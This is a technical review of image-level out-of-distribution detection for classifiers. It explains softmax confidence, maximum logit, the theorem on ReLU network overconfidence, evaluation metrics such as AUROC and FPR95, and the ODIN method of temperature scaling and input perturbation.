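# Image-level out-of-distribution detection with softmax confidence, input perturbation, ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

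## What an image-level novelty detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. For an image classifier, the usual case is a picture of something outside its list of classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The system should reject these images, but without a detector it labels them as dishes.

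Research on out-of-distribution detection in deep networks began with the classifier's own outputs. Four families of methods use these outputs to give each picture a single score: the maximum softmax probability, ODIN (which slightly alters the picture before scoring it), ensembles of networks, and Bayesian estimates of uncertainty.

### Why a classifier names a known class for every picture

A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers for an image, one per class, which are known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If fᵢ is the logit of class i, then

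pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where the sum runs over all K classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest pᵢ. Since the probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, no share is left over for "none of these", and some known class always comes out on top. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) located much of the problem in this closed nature of the softmax and proposed a replacement, OpenMax, that drops the restriction.

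The design makes sense if the images a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Where the assumption fails, one repair is to add a class for everything else, as biologists who sort plankton images have often done. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that this class is open-ended, so a training set can hardly contain a representative sample of it.

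The probabilities also mislead. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get softmax probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, the probability of its class rises to 94%, because the exponential function magnifies small differences. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, say this is why high-confidence predictions are so common, even on nonsense. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

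Predictive entropy summarises the whole set of probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three classes is 1.10. The first set of logits above has an entropy of 0.83, and the second has 0.27.

High entropy can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, as when a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, because limited training data fit many models about equally well. Predictive entropy combines the two, and Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian method, offers a way to separate them.

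### One score and one threshold

A detector keeps the classifier's label unchanged and adds a score S(x) for the image x. Throughout this report, a high score means that the image looks familiar. The maximum softmax probability already follows this convention, but entropy must be negated. The operator picks a threshold λ, and the system accepts the image and its label if S(x) is above λ. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and either sends the image to a person or falls back on a cautious default. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, uses the opposite convention, so a high score there means that the image looks unfamiliar.

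Operators rarely have unfamiliar images when they set the threshold λ, so they commonly choose the value that accepts 95% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images this threshold wrongly accepts depends on which ones turn up later. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, report that such thresholds can accept between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar images.

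A single score for a whole image suits a photograph of one object better than a street scene, where nearly all of the frame still shows ordinary road, cars and people even if a crate lies on the road. In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) show an example in which a network that labels every pixel mistook two storage crates for road. Scoring each pixel separately made the crates stand out. But when Angus and colleagues adapted image-level methods to score pixels, the ranking of the methods changed and all of them did significantly worse.

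### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and the same classes as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from another source, and in most of the tests that follow they belong to a class absent from the training set.

Images seen in use can differ from the training images in two ways. Semantic shift brings in new classes. Covariate shift changes the style or quality of the images but not their classes, as when a photograph becomes a sketch or the lens is dirty. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred image of a dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still recognise it. Yang and colleagues also treat semantic shift as the main concern of OOD detection, but they allow for exceptions because the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application. The makers of a medical classifier, for example, may want it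 to reject any image that departs from the training data, whether or not it shows a new disease.

Unfamiliar images are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of other everyday objects are near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. Sorting by meaning in this way doesn't work with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" on that benchmark partly means "difficult to detect".

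Novelty detection and open-set recognition address much the same problem as OOD detection. A novelty detector only has to decide whether an image belongs to the training categories, of which there may be just one, and need not tell those categories apart. An open-set recognition system must both classify images from the known classes correctly and reject those from unknown ones. OOD detection has the same two requirements when the classifier has several classes, and Yang and colleagues find that the two fields then differ mainly in how they test. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, training on some classes and holding back the rest, whereas OOD researchers bring in a second dataset. This difference seems to matter little for the choice of method. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran leading methods from each field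 on the other's tests and found that performance on the two correlates strongly.

Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Zhang and colleagues found none in the founding or theoretical papers and proposed their own, which compares two distributions over pairs of an image and its label. The second distribution is OOD relative to the first if one can always find a region that holds as close to 100% of the second's probability, and as close to 0% of the first's, as one likes. A car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the pair "this picture, car" has zero probability there. The definition depends on labels, but a detector receives only the image.

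Theorists have mostly assumed that out-of-distribution inputs come from a second distribution and asked whether a learner can tell it from the training distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) restates the basic limit that, in general, no detector can be free of error when the same inputs can arise under both distributions.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, doubt that a boundary between in-distribution and OOD images exists. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show a step at which the photographs leave the distribution. They concede that new classes are an easier case, although an image can be so badly damaged that its old label no longer clearly applies. They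 consider an unambiguous alternative, calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level, but this definition depends on the classifier and can't be applied to a single image.

In practice, researchers by convention treat the test images that come with the training set as ID and take OOD images from another dataset. But those test images are not always ID. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that, on careful re-examination, belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

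### The datasets that recur

The same few public datasets appear in almost every experiment. The sizes below come from Hendrycks and Gimpel, Zhang and colleagues, and *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN.

| Dataset | What the pictures show | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey tones | 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, 10 classes |
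| notMNIST | letters in printed typefaces | a common source of unfamiliar images for MNIST classifiers |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 10 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs in the same format, with a wider range of subjects | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 100 classes |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 10 classes |
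| LSUN | indoor and outdoor scenes | 10,000 test images, 10 kinds of scene |
| TinyImageNet | a subset of ImageNet | 10,000 test images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet | photographs of animals, plants and objects | 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes in the usual version |

Each test pairs two of these datasets. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means researchers trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, then mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with SVHN's images of house numbers.

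### Three measures of a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that the detector finds against the share of negatives that it wrongly includes, across all thresholds. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn ID image has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD image. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

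The AUROC measures only ranking, not how far apart the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary detectors that both have an AUROC of 100%. One separates the two groups so widely that almost any threshold works, while the other leaves such a narrow gap that a small error in the threshold ruins the result.

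The AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common each kind of image is. Precision is the share of images labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that the detector finds. A random detector has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's pairings, a third of the images were ID, so guessing scored 33% when ID images were the positives and 67% when OOD images were. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportions of ID and OOD images.

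FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts at the single threshold λ where it accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on a CIFAR-10 classifier against shrunken TinyImageNet images and found an AUROC of 94.1% but an FPR95 of 40.8%. On the stray ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, no combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51%.

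This definition takes ID images as the positive class, as Liang and colleagues do. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead takes OOD images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, along with some papers that specify neither. The choice affects the AUPR and FPR95 but not the AUROC. Han and colleagues computed both versions of FPR95 for plankton species that resemble the known ones. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 35.3% with ID images as positives and 18.9% with OOD images as positives. For OpenMax, the two figures were 89.0% and 17.3%.

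Treating ID images as the positives is more practical because the threshold then depends only on familiar images, which the operator has, and stays the same whatever OOD images appear. In the reverse convention, the threshold changes with each OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this kind of tailoring because a working system has to use a single threshold.

### What the scores mean when novelty is rare

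Suppose a detector receives 1,000 images, 10 of which are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and its FPR95 is 40%, close to the figure that Liang and colleagues measured. The detector accepts 4 of the 10 OOD images and flags the other 6. It also flags 5% of the 990 ID images, which makes about 50 false alarms. So 6 of its roughly 56 alarms are correct, or about 11%.

The general formula is

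precision = π·c / (π·c + (1 − π)·a)

where π is the share of novel images, c the share of them that the detector catches, and a the share of familiar images that it wrongly flags. Here π is 0.01, c is 0.6 and a is 0.05. If half the images were novel, as in many a benchmark, the same detector would be right in 92% of its alarms. The effect is general to the search for rare things. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated pictures, applied the formula to an ensemble and found that nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false if 1% of pictures were synthetic.

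Even with a better score that caught all 10 novel images, the detector would still raise 50 false alarms, because the threshold is set to reject 5% of familiar images. Only 17% of its alarms would be right. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that the false-alarm rate also drifts when the mix of known classes changes. In this example, a rise of one percentage point would add about ten false alarms, as many as there are novel images.

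The operator can lower the threshold to accept 99% of familiar images, but the detector then misses more novel ones. For the maximum softmax probability on the look-alike plankton, Han and colleagues found that this raised the share of novel images accepted from 35.3% to 70.5%. With 10 novel images in 1,000, false alarms would drop from about 50 to 10 and the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 12% to 23%, but the detector would catch only three of the ten novel images instead of six or seven.

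## Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an image x is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

A classifier already computes the maximum softmax probability when it predicts a class, so using it as a detector requires no extra computation and no out-of-distribution images for training. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and papers on newer detectors still routinely compare against it.

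### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the score could separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones (error detection, where every image is ID) and ID images from OOD ones (OOD detection). Since both tasks use the same score, a low MSP doesn't show whether an image is a hard example of a known class or OOD.

The MNIST digit classifier was a simple network with three layers of 256 units. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were 40-layer residual networks, a standard design for photographs. All three networks were trained only to classify.

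In error detection, the AUROC is the chance that a correctly classified image has a higher MSP than a misclassified one. It was lower on datasets where the classifiers made more errors, at 97% on MNIST (1.7% error rate), 93% on CIFAR-10 (5.0%) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (20.7%).

The out-of-distribution images included photographs from SUN, which covers 397 scene categories, and handwritten characters from Omniglot. Others were random noise, with pixel values drawn from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution.

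| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean MSP of the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 95% | 87% |
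| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | notMNIST printed letters | 85% | 92% |

The printed letters were the hardest to detect. Their mean MSP was 92%, higher than the 86% mean for digits that the same classifier misread. A system that rejects low scores would therefore tend to discard misread digits before letters.

These figures may slightly overstate the method's performance. Hendrycks and Gimpel write in one place that the ID group contained all the test images and in another that it contained only the correctly classified ones. In the tests with Gaussian noise, the share of ID images was 50% for MNIST, 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. This share falls as the classifier's error rate rises, which suggests that they left out the misclassified images. Those images tend to have low scores, so they are the ID images most easily mistaken for OOD ones. They make up a fifth of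 the CIFAR-100 test set.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the full set of probabilities is from an even spread. This is close to using entropy, and its results correlated highly with those of the MSP. They got better results with a more elaborate detector, for which they added a part to a digit classifier that reconstructs the input image, then trained a small scoring network to tell clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. On printed letters, which it had not seen in training, this detector raised the AUROC from 87% to 100%.

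### How a misleading probability can still rank images

The MNIST classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) averaged 91% on Gaussian noise, yet the same probabilities gave an AUROC of 90%. This is possible because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank digits above noise. If every digit had an MSP of 99% and every noise image had 91%, a threshold of 95% would separate the two groups perfectly, even though 91% is far too high for noise.

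This is also why operators set the threshold from the scores of familiar images rather than from the probability scale. A rule such as "accept the label if its probability is above 50%" would accept most of the noise images.

A single classifier gives the familiar images the same scores in every test. In the MNIST rows of the table, the AUROC falls steadily as the mean MSP of the unfamiliar images rises from 83% to 92%. Comparing different classifiers is less straightforward. The CIFAR-100 classifier was less confident about SUN scenes than the CIFAR-10 classifier (56% against 72%), but it was worse at detecting them, probably because a classifier with 100 classes is also less confident about familiar images.

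### The maximum logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Take an image with logits 5, 2 and 1. Its MSP is

1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.936

Adding a constant c to every logit doesn't change the MSP, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by eᶜ, which cancels out. An image with logits 10, 7 and 6 therefore has the same MSP as one with logits 5, 2 and 1. If familiar images tend to have higher logits overall, the MSP discards that information.

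Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit itself as the score:

MaxLogit(x) = maxᵢ fᵢ

Their argument concerns classifiers with many similar classes. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a clear photograph of a dog can produce high logits for two of them. If the logits are 10, 10 and 1, the MSP is only 50%, which reflects doubt about the breed even though the picture clearly shows a dog. An image with logits 5, 2 and 1 has an MSP of 93.6%. If this second image is the unfamiliar one, the MSP ranks the two images incorrectly, while the maximum logits, 10 and 5, rank them correctly.

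Hendrycks and colleagues tested both scores on ResNet-50 networks trained on either ImageNet or Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The unfamiliar images included computer-generated blobs, photographs of textures, and scenes from Places69, which covers 69 other categories.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
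| ImageNet | textures | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% |
| ImageNet | blobs | 80% | 79% |
| Places365 | blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Places365 | textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places365 | Places69 scenes | 61% | 64% |

Averaged over all the tests for each classifier, including noise, the maximum logit lowered the FPR95 from 41.3% to 35.8% on ImageNet and from 53.0% to 36.6% on Places365. The mean AUROC on Places365 rose by about ten points, but around half of that came from the blobs alone. On Places69, where the unfamiliar images most resemble the training images, the AUROC rose by three points, but the FPR95 also rose, from 88% to 89%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, the mean AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

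The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels. Such a classifier scores each label separately, so its probabilities don't have to add up to one and the MSP has no natural meaning. For networks trained on the multi-label datasets PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, the maximum logit had AUROCs of 90.9% and 90.3%. Applying a softmax to the MS-COCO logits and using the MSP instead lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

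*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) recommends the same score for a different reason. Images of new classes tend to produce weaker activity in a network's last layers, which lowers the logits, but the softmax removes much of this difference. That loss probably doesn't fully explain the maximum logit's advantage, though. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a method that records the typical softmax probabilities for each predicted class, then scores a new image by how far its probabilities are from the nearest typical set. An image of a dog that splits its probability between two breeds can then look normal. This method can't use the level of the logits, yet its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 36.1%, almost the same as the maximum logit's.

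Later researchers disagree about how well the maximum logit works. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call it the simplest and most powerful method, but they found that some of the other large logits are also useful, and that combining these with the maximum reduced the FPR95 on an ImageNet benchmark by 6.73%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a softmax score computed after dividing the logits by a constant generally separates ID and OOD images better than the maximum logit, because the softmax takes every class into account.

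Detection depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the choice of score. *Open-Set Recognition* found that better training on the known classes was enough to make plain MSP competitive with specialised methods for rejecting new classes.

### Why ReLU networks can become certain far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general limit on scores of this kind. The theorem applies to networks that use the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It covers most ordinary image classifiers of the time, including those with convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling.

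The proof treats an image x as a list of pixel values and multiplies all of them by a growing number α. This moves the input along a straight line away from the origin.

1. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (passing its value through) or off (giving zero). As long as this pattern of on and off doesn't change, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The number of possible patterns is finite, so the space of inputs splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the network follows one linear formula in each.

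2. These regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. The line αx therefore can't leave a region and later return. With finitely many regions to pass through, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

3. In that last region, the logit of class i is

 fᵢ(αx) = α⟨vᵢ, x⟩ + aᵢ

 where vᵢ is a list of weights, aᵢ is a constant, and ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying matching entries of vᵢ and x and adding up the results. Every logit now changes at a steady rate as α grows.

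4. Let k be the class for which ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ is largest. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability is

 pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α⟨vₖ − vᵢ, x⟩ + aᵢ − aₖ))

 where the sum runs over the other classes. Each term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so pₖ approaches 100%.

With two classes, if the larger logit exceeds the other by α, the maximum softmax probability is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

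The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights vᵢ within a region, because two such classes could stay tied however far the image is scaled. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The result holds for almost every starting image x, except those that lie in a direction where two classes tie exactly.

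Dividing the logits by a fixed number, as ODIN does, only delays the rise in confidence. Using the maximum logit does not help either, because it also grows without limit whenever ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is positive. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method using only the classifier's output can identify these inputs, and that the network or its training has to change. They also prove that an older type of network, which compares each input with stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Bayesian treatment of the weights may also fix the problem.

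### What the theorem means for real images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1. Doubling a pixel value of 0.6, for example, gives 1.2, which is outside that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

They then tested how much protection the limited range of pixel values gives. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing values of α until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for the MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images. Valid images that produce very high confidence are therefore easy to construct, but they look very unlike photographs. When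 α is 8.1, for example, about 88% of evenly distributed pixel values end up at the maximum, which leaves an almost uniformly bright image with some darker specks.

The same ordinary networks behaved quite differently on real images. With the MSP as the score, the SVHN classifier, trained on house numbers, had an AUROC of 93.8% against CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.0% against SVHN and 85.6% against CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier was the weakest, with 71.0% against SVHN. All four results are well above the 50% expected from guessing. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 fell to 3.5% only when Hein and colleagues altered noise images to maximise the classifier's confidence. The altered noise then nearly always had a higher MSP than a real test image.

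They also trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including noise altered in this way. For CIFAR-10, the share of rescaled noise images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the AUROC against house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%. But the AUROC against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.2%. Overconfidence on noise therefore does not seem to be the main reason these near-OOD images are hard to detect.

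### Why the score works as well as it does

Softmax scores detect unfamiliar images better than chance, with published AUROCs ranging from 75% to 99%. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only one to five points. Many researchers have argued that softmax probabilities can't express epistemic uncertainty, the doubt that comes from limited training data, but *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that if this were strictly true, softmax scores should do no better than chance.

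Their explanation starts from the last layer of the network. Before computing logits, the network summarises the image in a list of numbers z, called its features. Each class has a list of weights wᵢ of the same length. Leaving out the small constants that some networks add, the logit of class i is

fᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, pictured as an arrow, and θᵢ is the angle between that arrow and the arrow for class i. The length reflects how strongly the image shows the features that the network uses to tell classes apart, and the angle reflects how well the combination of those features matches a known class.

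Pearce and colleagues found that training tends to give the classes' final-layer weight vectors similar lengths and spread them out almost evenly. With three classes, an even spread puts the vectors 120 degrees apart. The features of each class's images then cluster around that class's vector, leaving plenty of room between the vectors where no class has a high probability. To test whether this arrangement matters, they fixed the vectors of a small digit classifier in various positions and trained the rest of the network. All the versions classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or learned vectors had high AUROCs for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing.

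Unfamiliar images land in the space between the arrows only if the earlier layers process them differently from familiar ones. Training makes these layers respond to features that distinguish the known classes, such as the strokes of particular digits. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, which shortens z, or combines them in unusual ways, which turns z away from every class arrow.

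If the arrows are perfectly spread and z is equally far from all classes except the nearest, the MSP has a simple form. With the class arrows scaled to length one, it is

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle to the nearest class. Take ten classes and an image that points straight at one of them, so that cos θ = 1, with ‖z‖ = 5. Its MSP is 97%. Shortening z to 3 lowers the MSP to 76%. Keeping the length at 5 but turning z until cos θ = 0.6 lowers it to 80%. Both changes together bring it down to 48%.

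Pearce and colleagues also tested the filtering directly. They trained a classifier on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then showed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable features of the digits.

This account also explains why the familiar diagrams of overconfident networks mislead. Their inputs are usually two-dimensional, so the most obvious way for an input to be far from the data is to be a magnified copy of a training example. This is the case the theorem covers, and magnifying the input also lengthens z. But magnifying a photograph this way mostly just brightens it, and it is not clear that a detector should reject a bright picture of a digit. With only two input numbers, the network also has hardly any features to extract, so the filtering cannot develop.

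Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found similar behaviour across eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards the single prediction that would do best if the input were ignored. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, which is the lowest possible MSP. The features of unfamiliar inputs shrank as they passed through the layers, so the output depended mostly on constants in the network rather than on the input.

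Kang and colleagues mainly studied changes of style, noise and viewpoint while keeping the classes the same, so their results are only indirect evidence about new classes. They also found exceptions. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved further from the default answer. One type of noise had the same effect in a network that estimates age from faces, perhaps because the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

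### Where the score fails

An unfamiliar image can get a high MSP in two main ways. Its features may lie further out along a class arrow than those of the training images, where confidence is even higher. The theorem describes this kind of extrapolation. Or its features may coincide with those of a familiar image because the network has discarded the information that distinguishes them. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. In one of their examples, a clothing classifier consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots.

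To compare the two causes, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. The mean AUROC was 87.7% for the MSP and 88.4% for entropy. They then replaced the softmax score with an estimate of how common an image's features were among the training images, which raised the mean AUROC to 92.6%. This score can detect features that lie far from those of the training images, but it can't separate features that coincide. They therefore attribute 4.2 points of entropy's shortfall from 100% to extrapolation and inherently ambiguous familiar images, and the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap.

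The split is approximate because the overlap figure also includes any error in estimating how common the features are. It also varied widely between datasets, with overlap accounting for 0.5 points for the MNIST classifier and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. If these figures are roughly right, a better formula for the score can recover only part of the loss, because two images with the same features have the same logits and therefore the same MSP and maximum logit.

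Richer features can reduce the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to five smaller datasets, the mean AUROC of the MSP rose to 99.0%. This was an easy test, however, because the datasets showed subjects as different as satellite views, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. In all their experiments the OOD images came from an unrelated dataset, and they warn that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of OOD images.

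## ODIN: temperature scaling and input perturbation

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", also scores an image by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), but with two changes. It divides the logits by a large number, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2017, and in their tests both changes made familiar and unfamiliar images easier to tell apart. Like the plain MSP, ODIN works with an existing classifier without retraining.

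### The procedure

The number that divides the logits is the temperature, T. With it, the probability of class i becomes

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A larger T flattens the probabilities but never changes which class is most probable. Let S(x; T) be the largest of these probabilities. ODIN handles an image x as follows.

1. The classifier computes the logits of x, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label, as usual.

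2. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, gives the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels. This is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, each showing how fast the score would change if that value went up.

3. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

   x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

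4. The classifier processes the altered image x̃, which gives the final score S(x̃; T).

5. The detector accepts the image if this score is above the threshold λ.

ODIN takes the label from the original image, so it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. The changes to the image are invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical ε of 0.0014 is about a third of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

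Step 3 resembles a well-known adversarial attack that moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the true label's probability, so that the classifier makes a mistake. ODIN instead moves each pixel in the direction that raises the probability of the class the classifier predicted. It therefore needs no true label and can treat familiar and unfamiliar images the same way.

ODIN takes more computation than the plain MSP because it needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the network, while the MSP needs one forward pass. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, timed ODIN against their own detector, which also needs a single forward pass. They used two common designs of image classifier, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. For 128 images, ODIN took 0.19 seconds on the DenseNet and 0.61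 on the Wide ResNet, while their detector took 0.08 and 0.22.

### Why a high temperature helps

Suppose a three-class classifier produces logits (6, 4, −6) for a familiar image and (4, 1, 1) for an unfamiliar one. The plain MSP is higher for the unfamiliar image, but a high enough temperature corrects the order.

| T | Score of the familiar image | Score of the unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
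| 2 | 0.730 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.472 | 0.403 |
| 100 | 0.3488 | 0.3400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3349 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the two largest logits. The familiar image's score is lower because its second logit is only 2 below the first, and having a third logit 12 below the first raises the score very little. At a high temperature, both gaps affect the score.

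To see this in general, let Δᵢ be the lead of the top logit over the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the largest exponential gives

S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δᵢ/T))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. If T is much larger than every lead, exp(−Δᵢ/T) is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/2T², and so

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − ((K − 1)/T) · (U₁ − U₂/2T))

Here U₁ is the mean of the leads and U₂ is the mean of their squares. A larger U₁ raises the score and a larger U₂ lowers it. In the example, the familiar image has leads of 2 and 12, so U₁ is 7 and U₂ is 74. The unfamiliar image has two leads of 3, so U₁ is 3 and U₂ is 9. At T = 1,000 the U₂ term subtracts only 0.037 from the familiar image's U₁ of 7, so the mean lead determines the ranking.

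Liang and colleagues measured both quantities on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar images tended to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. But among images with the same U₁, the familiar ones also had a larger U₂, which makes detection harder. They think this is because some of the known classes look more alike than others. For a picture of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the one for "dog", while those for vehicles were far below. A cropped picture from TinyImageNet also had one large logit, but the rest were close to each other.

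The approximation is accurate only when T is large, but for a given mean lead, uneven leads lower the score at any temperature. The exponential function is convex, so the sum of the terms exp(−Δᵢ/T) is smallest when all the leads are equal. At high temperatures, the reduction in the score is negligible.

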